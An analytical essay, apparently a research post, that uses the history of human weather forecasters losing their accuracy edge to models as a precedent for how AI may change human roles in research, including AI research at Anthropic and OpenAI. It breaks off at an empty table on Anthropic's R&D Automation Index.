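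A forecaster can read the model's guidance before issuing a forecast without losing information. Suppose the model's error is 3°F, the forecaster's own view has an error of 4°F, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The best weighted average of the two has an error of 2.4°F. If the forecaster reads the guidance and issues a forecast halfway between the two, its error is 2.5°F, which is better than either source alone. Averaging the issued forecast with the model's again, using the best weights, reduces the error to the same 2.4°F. The issued forecast's error has a correlation of 0.6 with the model's error, but only because the forecast already includes the model's prediction.

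If the forecaster stops forming a separate view and the 4°F estimate starts to follow the guidance, the independent information is lost and no choice of weights can recover it. One precaution is to ask for the person's judgement before showing them the model's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a team of human and AI scientists work out when to get independent judgements before the two sides communicate.

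The 0.88 correlation between the Weather Prediction Center's yearly rain scores and those of the GFS does not measure $r$, because two sources can have good and bad years together and still miss on different days. Some direct evidence suggests that human and computer forecasts have held separate information. *Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts* describes a 2005 study in which Stern treated the two as partly independent and used regression to find the best weights for combining them. The combination explained more of the variation in the observed weather for temperatures, rainfall amounts and the chance of rain taken together.

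### How a less accurate source can still help

A forecaster doesn't need to be as accurate as the model to improve on it. In the last row of the table, the human's error was twice the model's and the gain was zero. If their errors had been uncorrelated instead of correlated at 0.5, giving the human's forecast its best weight, 20%, would have cut the error by 11%.

Two recent studies tested this idea with learned weather models. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology worked with three forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts: a single numerical run, a numerical ensemble and a learned model called AIFS. They scored forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind speed at 569 weather stations over about 16 weeks in 2024.

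Blending the two numerical forecasts did little better than using the more accurate one alone. Adding AIFS made the blend significantly more accurate overall, and it helped even where AIFS was less accurate than one of the others. Trotta and colleagues chose the weights on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so the result doesn't come from fitting the weights to the test days.

The second study compared different pairs of models. It helps to rewrite the average squared error of a two-forecast blend as

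$$wh^2 + (1-w)m^2 - w(1-w)d^2$$

where $d^2$ is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The first two terms are the weighted average of the separate squared errors, and the last term is the reduction that comes from disagreement. If two forecasts are always identical, the reduction is zero.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, used a version of this formula for a score that compares the whole range of forecast probabilities with the observed temperature. They blended three ensembles for sites across the United Kingdom from November 2024 to January 2025: the Met Office's regional numerical ensemble, the European Centre's numerical ensemble, and the learned AIFS ensemble. The Met Office ensemble was the most accurate for the first four days, but blending it with the AIFS ensemble gave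 a better score than using it alone at every range from one to five days.

The learned ensemble was less accurate than the European numerical ensemble throughout those five days, but the two were about equally useful when blended with the British one. The learned ensemble's errors seem to have differed enough from the British ensemble's to make up for its lower accuracy. Two days ahead, disagreement between the learned and British ensembles improved the blend's score by about 12%, compared with about 11% for the European and British ensembles.

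Disagreement helped less, by about 9%, when the researchers blended the two European ensembles with each other. The learned model had trained on a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre made with its own numerical model, so the two may have made similar errors. This pair also scored worse than the other pairs at nearly every range, mostly because the other blends contained the British ensemble, which was the most accurate and usually had 80% of the weight. The researchers chose which model got the larger weight by looking at the test period itself, which a weather service couldn't do in advance.

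These results confirm that a less accurate source can improve a good forecast, which is encouraging for human forecasters. But a learned model can now be that source instead of a person.

### Knowing when to step in

The formula assumes the same weight every day, but forecasters often leave the guidance alone and change it only when they think it is wrong. Such selective intervention can do better than a fixed weight because the size of a model's error varies from day to day. A person whose best fixed weight is zero could still improve the forecast on days when the guidance is unusually likely to be wrong, such as the first heat wave of a season. The large edits to MOS in 2012 suggest that forecasters could sometimes do this, at least against a weak baseline.

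However, the forecaster must recognise those days in advance. Suppose that over 100 days a model misses by 2°F on 90 ordinary days and by 8°F on 10 bad ones. The forecaster spots six of the bad days and halves the error on each, which removes 24°F of error. But the forecaster also makes needless edits on six ordinary days, raising the error on each from 2°F to 4°F, which adds 12°F. The net reduction is 12°F out of 260°F, or nearly 5%.

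Now suppose the model improves and has only five bad days. The forecaster still spots 60% of them, or three days, and removes 12°F of error. If the forecaster also still makes six needless edits, those add 12°F of error and cancel the gain. The forecaster catches the same share of the model's mistakes as before, but there are fewer to catch and still many good forecasts to change by mistake.

An experiment that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe shows how much this ability can vary between tasks. Participants saw a case and an AI system's prediction, sometimes with a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that kind, and then made the final decision. The researchers used the same design and the same level of AI accuracy for each task:

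| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the bird images and 88% of the reviews. A person who always knew which one to trust could have reached those figures. People got most of the way to 95% on the bird images. On the reviews, they were less accurate than if they had accepted every AI prediction, though still much more accurate than they were without the AI.

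Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, selective intervention would become harder as the model overtook people, because they would become less able to identify its errors.

### What experiments find when people work with AI

The bird and hotel-review results match a broader pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, covering tasks such as medical diagnosis and image classification. They measured gaps in average performance with Hedges' $g$, which divides each gap by the spread in the scores. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

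When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. A statistical combination would give a weaker source less weight, so the losses suggest that people gave their own judgement the wrong weight or used it in the wrong cases. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied.

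There were some reasons to hope these losses were temporary. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Tasks that involved creating something, rather than choosing between options, also had a small average gain of 0.19, but it was not statistically significant.

Newer evidence weakens this hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The 95% range for that loss, from 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps with the earlier one, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown.

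AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Comparing the combination with whichever source did better is also slightly biased, because part of that source's score may be luck. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than asking a person to check every answer. If each side takes the parts it does best, nobody has to spot the AI's errors case by case. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better when the two handled different parts of a task. But this comparison was exploratory, and the studies differed in many other ways. The 2024 review found only three experiments in which researchers assigned the parts in advance.

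These experiments probably understate what an experienced forecaster can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that a typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session and never told them the right answers. But forecasters can find out the next day whether an edit helped, and can do so for years.

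Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the outcomes. In those conditions, the combination beat the better of human and AI by 0.12 on average, compared with a loss of 0.17 elsewhere. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback, though still uncertain, and a loss of 0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues call the overall evidence tentative, and none of the studies varied feedback alone. Still, people probably can't learn when to trust an AI system without finding out when it was wrong.

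### Learning the weights requires observed errors

Statistical methods also depend on feedback, because the best weight depends on $m$, $h$ and $r$, which usually have to be estimated from past errors. Even with good records, the estimates can be too noisy to use. Wang and colleagues describe the long-standing puzzle that simple averages often beat supposedly optimal weights, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also finds that optimal weights do poorly on new data unless the forecasts are corrected. Trotta and colleagues had to smooth their weights because the best values jumped from hour to hour, partly because of random noise.

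Weather services can deal with this problem because they get new observations every day. In research, a human and an AI system may disagree about a result for years before anyone finds out who was right, if anyone ever does. Their disagreements alone don't show how much weight to give each one's judgment.

Suppose a model's forecast and a human's typically differ by 3.6°F. This fits a model error of 3°F, a human error of 4°F and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, and the human should then get 23% of the weight. It fits equally well if the two errors are swapped, but then the human should get 77%. Daily thermometer readings are needed to tell the two cases apart, and would soon do so.

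## What happened to forecasters' work as their accuracy advantage shrank

In January 2004, as many as 200 meteorologists met in Seattle to discuss what people would still do as computer forecasts improved. By that summer, an average of three model output statistics (MOS) forecasts was matching or beating National Weather Service forecasters at nearly all locations in Baars and Mass's comparison. The agency's forecasters kept their jobs despite losing most of their measured advantage. They still spent much of their time editing computer forecasts by hand in 2018, generally without improving them, according to Mass's *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (2018).

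### The debate among meteorologists

In October 1977, Len Snellman, who ran the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's Western Region, warned that many forecasters were accepting the model output and MOS guidance and simply putting them into words. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. He complained that forecasters were "operating more as communicators and less as meteorologists".

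In *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, their 2006 summary of the discussions at the Seattle meeting, Stuart, Market and colleagues reported that a main theme was a probable move from forecasting to communicating and interpreting. They thought this might improve the value of forecasts more than further gains in accuracy would. Another suggestion was that meteorologists would become "forecast managers" who, like airline pilots, would let the system run itself most of the time and take over at critical moments.

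Clifford Mass, a meteorologist at the University of Washington, predicted in a 2004 conference presentation, *The Role of Human Forecasters During the 21st Century*, that new models and post-processing would radically change how forecasts were made over the next decade. In 2018 he was still campaigning for much of that change, and he expected that in "perhaps ten years" people would no longer be able to contribute directly to the forecast. Other meteorologists had predicted in 2015 that forecasting might be completely automated in 10 to 20 years. Mass was right about the direction in 2004, but the National Weather Service changed its working methods much more slowly than he expected.

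The Seattle discussions had a follow-up for the American Meteorological Society's centenary. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) considered a scenario, some decades away, in which people mainly develop algorithms, verify forecasts and deal with users. Their consensus was that people would stay more involved than that, particularly in communication and helping users make decisions.

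Eighteen meteorologists and one cognitive-systems engineer reached this consensus after webinars and panel discussions that drew mostly other people in the field. Many of the 19 worked for weather services, so they were partly predicting the future of their own jobs. Yet they conceded, against their own interests, that automated forecasts may be more accurate than people's, and they expected that better guidance would probably limit forecasters' control over the forecast to high-impact events. Their view of routine prediction is therefore quite close to the scenario they rejected.

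### Whether people should leave the routine forecast

Mass makes the strongest case for taking people off routine forecasts. He notes that the National Blend was at least as accurate as the forecasters out to seven days, but his more important argument is that routine forecasting left them less time to talk to the people who used their forecasts. Forecasters were building a seven-day forecast on a grid with points 5 km apart or less. That made sense when models were too coarse to show local detail, but by 2018 the models showed that detail. Mass points to the 44 people who died in California's wine country in October 2017, when wildfires spread in weather that he calls highly predictable. He believes better communication can prevent such deaths, and a temperature forecast half a degree more accurate would not have helped.

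Editing also produces a single forecast, while an ensemble produces dozens of possible ones, and forecasters don't have time to edit them all. Because each local office edits its own area, the forecast can have artificial jumps at the boundaries between offices.

Private companies had already found another way to work. At The Weather Channel, forecasters draw a shape on a map and attach instructions that change the automated forecast inside it. Outside the shape, the automated forecast goes out unchanged. The company calls this "human over the loop".

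Mass wants the National Weather Service to keep employing forecasters but have them concentrate on the next few hours, dangerous weather, local research, and helping local agencies use forecasts. They would also work with model developers and step in on the rare occasions when the automated system fails.

A comment on his post gives anecdotal support for the argument about time. A university teacher who runs a forecasting contest wrote that an average of 45% of his students had beaten the National Weather Service over the past five years, and closer to 60% in the last five semesters. He thought one reason was that the agency's forecasters had many other duties, while his students could concentrate on a few places.

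The best argument for keeping people involved is that routine forecasts are practice for the difficult ones. A forecaster who steps in only a few times a year has to notice that the model is going wrong, work out why, and be confident enough to override it. One reader of Mass's post expected forecasters to become complacent and miss the failure until it was too late. Another replied by citing Air France Flight 447. In 2009 its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after the speed sensors iced up, and the crew lost control of a plane they could have flown by hand. The comparison with pilots reassured people in Seattle, but it can also be a warning.

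Defenders of the human role also object to judging forecasters by average accuracy. In 2006 Stuart and colleagues wrote that routine scores for temperature and the chance of rain probably hide what people contribute, and that verification should emphasize high-impact weather. That is reasonable, but the results so far are mixed. Forecasters only tied with the corrected ensemble on three-inch rainfalls a day ahead in 2012, but they beat the guidance at catching hurricanes that strengthened rapidly.

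*The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* gives a physical reason to expect people to remain useful in forecasting severe weather. An error of about 1°C in the air temperature roughly 3 km up can make a model wrong about whether thunderstorms form. But a person looking at the same observations has no better estimate of that temperature, so the forecaster's advantage has to come from something else, such as seeing on radar that a storm is already developing where the model predicted none.

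Both sides of the debate want forecasters to spend their time on dangerous weather and on users. They disagree about whether forecasters can keep the skill to intervene if they stop making routine forecasts, and Mass's plan depends on their keeping it. As a compromise, forecasters could write a forecast before seeing the guidance, have it scored, and then issue the automated one. This would give them practice without making the public forecast worse, but it would take some of the time Mass wants to free.

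### The work that remained

#### Deciding when to depart from the guidance

When the National Blend was new, surveys and interviews with National Weather Service forecasters suggested that they could improve on it mostly in rain forecasts for the next day or two. They could use fresh observations and high-resolution models that the Blend didn't yet include. Some also departed from it because a model had done badly recently, but post-processing can account for that too.

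Hurricane specialists make similar decisions. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP, in an article published by The Straits Times, that specialists use experience to decide which models best represent a particular storm, and then blend them. But he also named HCCA, the center's own automated blend, among the best-performing aids for track and intensity, along with Google DeepMind's model. HCCA is therefore a strong competitor to the specialists at blending. Brown's point about live aircraft and satellite data is a better argument for keeping the specialists, at least until models can use that data as quickly.

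At the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, researchers are trying to automate part of the decision about where meteorologists should look for hazards. Ramsdale's *Towards a Future Forecast Process* describes training a machine-learning system on past severe weather warnings to highlight possible hazards for meteorologists to examine. This would save them from searching through far too much data, but they would also depend on the system to point out the right hazards unless somebody kept checking the rest of the map.

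#### Catching faulty data and output

Software now does most of the checking of weather observations, because there are too many for people to go through. Forecasters can still catch faults it misses. For example, they may lay a satellite image over the model's starting conditions and see that the model has put a storm in the wrong place. In 2022 Stuart and colleagues also warned that a learned model's output may be unrealistic for extreme events with few or no precedents in its training data.

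These faults are becoming harder to see because high-resolution models produce simulated radar images that look very much like real ones. A forecaster can be lulled into treating them as fact.

#### Evaluating new models

Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, gave its forecasters a substantial part in testing a learned weather model called AICON. The model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025 but didn't enter full operational use until 2 March 2026 (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *AICON*). During those six months, forecasters compared its output almost daily with that of ICON, the service's main numerical model, and several other models.

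The forecasters looked mainly at predictions of rain, temperature, wind and pressure up to three days ahead, focusing on Germany and Central Europe. They judged AICON about as good as ICON and useful in their daily work. AICON predicted rain along fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains, and tended to underestimate strong winds.

It is hard to say how much this added to the ordinary statistical tests, because the forecasters used no quantitative measures. Some of their impressions matched the statistics. For instance, they noticed that AICON's forecasts were smoother than ICON's, and a separate analysis of the model's output found the same. This agreement is reassuring, but the statistical analysis would have found the smoothness without the forecasters.

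The forecasters were also unlikely to see one of AICON's faults, because they were checking the next three days over Germany and the fault appears in forecasts more than about three days ahead. In those forecasts, AICON produces unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coastlines, always the same ones. Göcke and colleagues show this by comparing seven-day forecasts with satellite estimates of rainfall.

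The service wanted forecasters to find the model's faults, but also to learn how it tends to behave and to build trust in it, since its output now helps them decide when to issue weather warnings. They can't do that from a table of average errors alone.

#### Explaining risk

Before a snowstorm in December 2019, the National Weather Service office in Albany, New York, gave people three snowfall amounts to plan for: the most likely amount, an "expect at least this much" amount that the snowfall had a 90% chance of exceeding, and a "worst case scenario" that it had only a 10% chance of exceeding. Software helps produce these numbers. A forecaster can then explain to a school superintendent that the range is wide because nobody yet knows where the snow will turn to sleet, and help decide whether to close the schools.

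In 2022 Stuart and colleagues thought such decision support might become forecasters' most important role. Snellman's communicators probably have their best claim to being useful here, but the evidence for the value of decision support is much weaker than the evidence on accuracy. According to the 2006 paper, little was known about how the public used and understood forecasts.

Parts of this work are also open to automation. By 2018 a computer program was turning the National Weather Service's edited grids into text, and the National Hurricane Center has since worked on machine translation of the agency's bulletins into Spanish. Bell reports in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* that people at the Met Office were still drafting nearly 300 text products when it began testing whether AI could take over some of the writing. Government Transformation's *Case study* describes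 a Met Office prototype that took under five minutes to do a task that takes an expert between a few hours and a day. The prototype was only 52–62% accurate, so a meteorologist would have to check everything it produced, but its developers had spent just four weeks on it.

#### Carrying responsibility

The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* (2026), an announcement about its work with Google's latest weather model, calls expert meteorologists "indispensable" because they interpret subtle signals, resolve disagreements between models and deliver warnings. The Met Office employs these meteorologists, and the announcement offers no evidence that people resolve such disagreements better than an automated blend of the models does.

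The claim about warnings is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasters being more accurate. A warning can close roads and schools, and the public may want a person to make that decision and answer for it if it is wrong. A weather service could keep people in charge of warnings for this accountability even if they never improved the forecast. Their accuracy scores would then be of little use in deciding whether to keep them.

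### Whether forecasters lost their skill

Lance Bosart, a meteorologist at the University at Albany, argued in 2003 that forecasters who rely on MOS and the models in ordinary weather instead of thinking for themselves run a high risk of failing badly in unusual weather. He thought they needed to keep analyzing the atmosphere themselves to recognize when the guidance was wrong. By 2004 some meteorologists were claiming that forecasters' skills were already deteriorating.

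They attributed this to models disrupting the traditional order of work. Forecasters used to begin with the large-scale pattern and narrow their attention step by step to the local weather, which Snellman called the "forecast funnel". Once models could predict the large-scale pattern better than people, forecasters tended to start from the model's maps and gave less attention to the current state of the atmosphere.

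Project Phoenix, an Environment Canada experiment in the early 2000s, tested more directly how relying on models affects forecasts. A team of forecasters worked from observations and their own analysis, without model output, and the organizers compared their short-range forecasts with the official ones. Meteorologists usually cite the project as evidence that relying too much on models can make a forecast worse.

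That finding supports part of Bosart's argument, but it doesn't show that forecasters had lost their skill. Forecasters who do well without the models have evidently kept their skill and may not be using it on a normal shift. People may also concentrate harder in an experiment than on an ordinary day. The experiment took place before weather services had today's corrected ensembles and learned models, so forecasters would probably lose more accuracy by working without guidance now.

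Forecasters' shrinking lead over model guidance doesn't show that they lost skill, since better models would have shrunk it anyway. The Weather Prediction Center's results are some evidence against a general decline in skill, because its forecasters' lead over the European model in forecasting rain grew between 2008 and 2012. But they were specialists at a national center and may not have been typical.

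Forecasters who are short of time can also appear to lack skill. In the 2006 paper, forecasters complained that producing graphics and text could take more of their attention than analyzing the weather. A forecaster who copies the guidance because ten other products are due within the hour may still know how to improve it. To measure skill loss properly, researchers would have to test the same forecasters on comparable cases over many years, with the guidance hidden. Without such a test, nobody can say how much skill, if any, forecasters have lost, though the risk is plausible and other professions give reasons to take it seriously.

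### Why the jobs lasted, and what staffing can show

Forecasters' jobs lasted partly because new technology created work as well as removing it. Starting in the late 1990s, the National Weather Service had forecasters maintain detailed grids instead of writing text forecasts by hand. Software could produce many more products from those grids. Forecasters also had to predict more elements of the weather, further ahead. According to the 2006 paper, the time forecasting took was still growing.

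The need for warnings has probably protected forecasters' jobs more than any of this. Tornadoes and floods can come at any hour, so an office needs enough trained people to handle the most severe weather, and on quiet days they have time to edit temperatures. One reader of Mass's post said that forecasters made routine fair-weather forecasts "just for something to do, in effect", and that the agency would need its staff as long as it alone was responsible for warnings. If so, the amount by which forecasters improved on the guidance for tomorrow's high temperature was never a good guide to how many of them the agency would employ.

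In 2022 Stuart and colleagues went further and called it a misconception that more automation means fewer people, arguing that computerized workplaces need more experts to create, use and repair the technology. This may be true of weather forecasting as a whole, including the private companies that they expected to keep hiring. But a new software engineering job at a private company doesn't help a forecaster in Omaha who wants to keep forecasting. Some of the growth could also be in development and verification, which was the work in the scenario that Stuart and colleagues thought less likely.

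Staffing figures alone can't show how automation affected forecasters' jobs, because an agency's headcount also depends on its budget. The National Weather Service lost several hundred employees in 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and later received permission to hire again. Learned models were also entering use that year, so someone looking only at the fall in staff could easily mistake a political decision for the effect of automation. Separating the two would require a long staffing record that distinguishes forecasters from technicians and managers, and shows which posts the agency removed because software had taken over the work and which it left empty to save money. Meteorologists have mostly debated the question without such figures.

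Even then the causes would overlap, because automation can make a budget cut easier to defend. Another reader of Mass's post argued that private companies already made better routine forecasts, so the agency could stop making its own, issue warnings from a few regional offices and save taxpayers millions.

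## The argument from forecasters to researchers, premise by premise

The forecasters' record makes it tempting to predict that researchers will also lose most of their advantage to machines. Nobody seems to have published that argument in full, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. The accuracy that people add to the best automated forecasts fell towards zero.
2. It fell because models improved relative to people who used much the same information.
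3. Research resembles forecasting in the respects that caused this.
4. AI will keep improving at research.

Therefore what people add to research will fall, and their work will move to handling exceptions, checking results, setting aims and communicating.

### What the weather record can support

The scores support the claim that forecasters' added value fell, at least for most weather elements where anyone has compared forecasters with a strong baseline. They support the explanation for the fall less firmly, because forecasters also had less time for each forecast as their other duties grew.

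The explanation also depends on people and models having much the same information, but researchers often have information that an AI system lacks. A researcher may know that a sensor in the lab drifts on hot days, or that a colleague tried the same idea two years ago and never wrote it up.

AI companies are trying to close this gap. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that Anthropic named a lack of context as one of the main obstacles to automating its work, and responded with shared documents and tools. If this succeeds, researchers will lose some of their advantage even if AI models get no better at reasoning.

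#### Whether research resembles forecasting

The weather record can't show that research resembles forecasting, so this premise needs evidence from research. Africa lists five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task: how easy it is to check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on.

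*Africa* doesn't mention weather, but forecasting tomorrow's high temperature in Omaha does well on all five criteria. Checking the forecast with a thermometer costs almost nothing, the high temperature is exactly defined, the result is known within a day, the records go back decades, and the problem falls mostly within one science. Running an experiment to a clear specification also has most of these properties, but defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test an AI system for it has very few.

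There is also a difference in how the work fits together. A forecaster and a model predict the same number, so a good enough model makes the forecaster's number unnecessary. The steps of a research project depend on each other, and speeding up some of them leaves the project waiting for the rest. Amdahl's law describes this. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

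$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. The project now takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. The 20 days that a person still has to work have gone from 20% of the total to 71%, so a better or quicker person would now help much more than an even faster AI.

Something like this has already happened with code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. But a bottleneck protects people's role only while AI does that step badly. Once AI can review code nearly as well as a person, a company held up by human review has a strong reason to use AI instead.

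#### Whether AI will keep improving

The decades of improvement in weather models are no reason to expect AI to keep improving at research, so the evidence has to come from AI itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report in November 2026. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

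The argument also requires AI to improve relative to researchers who use AI and may be getting better at using it.

#### What follows if the premises are true

The four premises support only the first half of the conclusion, that people will add less to the research tasks they do now. The second half, that people will move to handling exceptions, checking, setting aims and communicating, also requires that AI be slower to master those tasks, or that institutions want people to do them anyway, as with storm warnings.

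Forecasting is a particularly poor guide to whether researchers will keep choosing the questions, because forecasters seldom had to decide what was worth predicting. The public wanted to know tomorrow's temperature and still does. The idea that researchers will keep this role therefore needs support from outside forecasting.

### Three readings of the precedent

#### People become marginal

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to take over most of AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, he puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't discuss forecasters, so any link between his view and the weather precedent is an inference.

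He argues that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it, and make it bigger again. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. AI can already do much of the engineering, so he thinks it could improve itself without being very creative, though more slowly than if it also had new ideas.

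The weak point in this argument is how much the rare ideas matter. If AI does 99% of the labor and a person occasionally supplies an idea that makes training several times cheaper, that person isn't marginal. Clark concedes that it's unclear how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. One of his examples shows AI trailing humans even in engineering. When AI agents further trained small language models without human help, the best scored 25–28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers had trained.

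#### People change roles

Africa expects a division of labor instead. In March 2026 Africa predicted that AI would do nearly all the well-specified technical work in alignment research within 6 to 12 months, but that within 18 months it wouldn't substantially take over judgments about which questions matter. Africa argues that good direction becomes more valuable as the technical work gets easier, because each decision about what to pursue leads to far more work. Africa doesn't mention weather either. The closest view among meteorologists is the consensus of Stuart and colleagues in 2022 that forecasters would move towards communication and decision support.

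Cheap experiments could also make good judgment less valuable. A lab that can test only two of its fifty ideas needs someone who can pick the right two, but it no longer needs that person once it can test all fifty. Africa reports a view that brute force can partly replace human intuition in machine learning, and suggests that a computer might be able to reach research taste by searching. It also describes the quantitative evidence on AI's ability to turn vague concerns into precise questions as thin, so the prediction about judgment is mostly an informed guess.

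#### The precedent does not carry over

On this view, forecasters did lose their advantage for the reasons given, but research is too different for that to tell us much. This reading is also a reconstruction, based on differences between forecasting and research, such as how easily anyone can check a result, rather than on an author who has compared the two and rejected the analogy.

If the analogy fails, researchers could do better or worse than forecasters. People may stay important for longer if research is harder to check than forecasts. But if AI also takes over AI development, people may lose more than forecasters did.

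#### How the readings fit together

The first two readings can both be true for a while. Forecasters now add little to the average accuracy of many forecasts, but they still have plenty to do. Clark and Africa disagree mainly about how soon AI could also do the remaining work.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has sketched three futures, which partly match these readings. In the first, AI progress stalls, which would make the premise of continued improvement false. The second is a version of the role-change reading. AI keeps making people more productive while they keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on this path. In the third, AI develops its own successors.

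Even the middle scenario could be bad for most researchers. If one person can direct what a hundred people do now, the number of research jobs depends on whether anyone wants to pay for a hundred times as much research.

### Forecaster or model developer?

Researchers and programmers, not forecasters, built the models that came to match forecasters. The model builders' success appears in the forecasting scores only as a harder baseline for forecasters to beat. A researcher could reasonably be compared with either the forecasters or the model builders.

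A biologist who asks an AI system to analyze data and then corrects the analysis is much like a forecaster. Someone else built the system, and the biologist starts from its output and decides whether to change it. But the biologist also thought of the experiment, designed it, and decided what the result meant. That is closer to the work of a model developer, who notices that a weather model handles clouds badly, proposes a better way to represent them, and tests whether the forecasts improve.

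The forecasting record contains no measure of what human developers add, because there was no automated developer to compare them with; the GFS, for example, doesn't rewrite its own equations. For most of what researchers do, then, the model developer is a better comparison than the forecaster, but the weather record offers less evidence about developers. The forecaster is a good comparison for reviewing AI output, which may become a larger part of researchers' work.

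At AI companies, AI now does some of the work of the people who build the models. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the current speedup to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers used the models mostly as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

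This makes AI research different from weather forecasting in two ways. First, better AI helps produce better AI, whereas a better temperature forecast doesn't help anyone write the next weather model. Second, AI researchers have fewer other jobs to move into. A forecaster could in principle move into developing models, but an AI researcher whose work AI takes over can't count on doing the same, because developing models is the work being taken over.

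### What added value would mean in research

If the argument is right, what people add to AI will fall. Testing this requires comparing AI working alone with AI working with a person, on the same tasks and with the same budget. The score could be a trained model's accuracy on data nobody used to build it, and the person's added value is the percentage by which they raise the score above that of AI alone.

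Equal budgets matter because the money spent on a person could buy more computing instead. At OpenAI in mid-August 2026, the median researcher using coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If a researcher's time costs $2,000 a day, a fair test would add that money to the budget of the AI working alone. The budget would more than quadruple in the median case, from $600 to $2,600, but would rise only from $7,000 to $9,000 for the heavy user. Leaving out the cost of people would therefore overstate their value most when they use little AI.

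Weather services can make this comparison with little extra work, because the guidance exists whether or not a forecaster edits it. Researchers would have to run each project twice. It would take less work to copy the project when a person steps in and let the AI continue without help on the copy. Comparing the two results would show whether the intervention helped, and by how much, but only if repeated many times, since AI agents don't always do the same thing twice.

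Neither design would measure the value of choosing the question, because both versions of the project start with the same question. Letting the AI choose its own would fix that, but the two projects would then answer different questions, and someone would have to judge which answer mattered more.

#### Why most experiments measure the reverse

Most studies of AI in research and programming measure how much AI improves people's performance, which can be very different from how much people improve AI's. If a person alone scores 20 on a task, AI alone scores 90, and the two together score 92, AI has improved the person's score by 360%, while the person has improved AI's score by about 2%.

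METR (2026) has run two rounds of an experiment comparing how long software developers take with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the later round, tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR warns that the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

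A test comparing AI alone with AI plus a person would avoid part of this problem, because no participant would have to work without AI. It would still need a representative set of tasks, including those where people expect to add nothing.

According to The Decoder, no one has yet run an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI, and it would be hard to organize. METR says such an experiment would be extremely informative. Adding a group in which the AI worked alone would let it measure the human contribution as well.

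### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

#### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the levels that matter most here:

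| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
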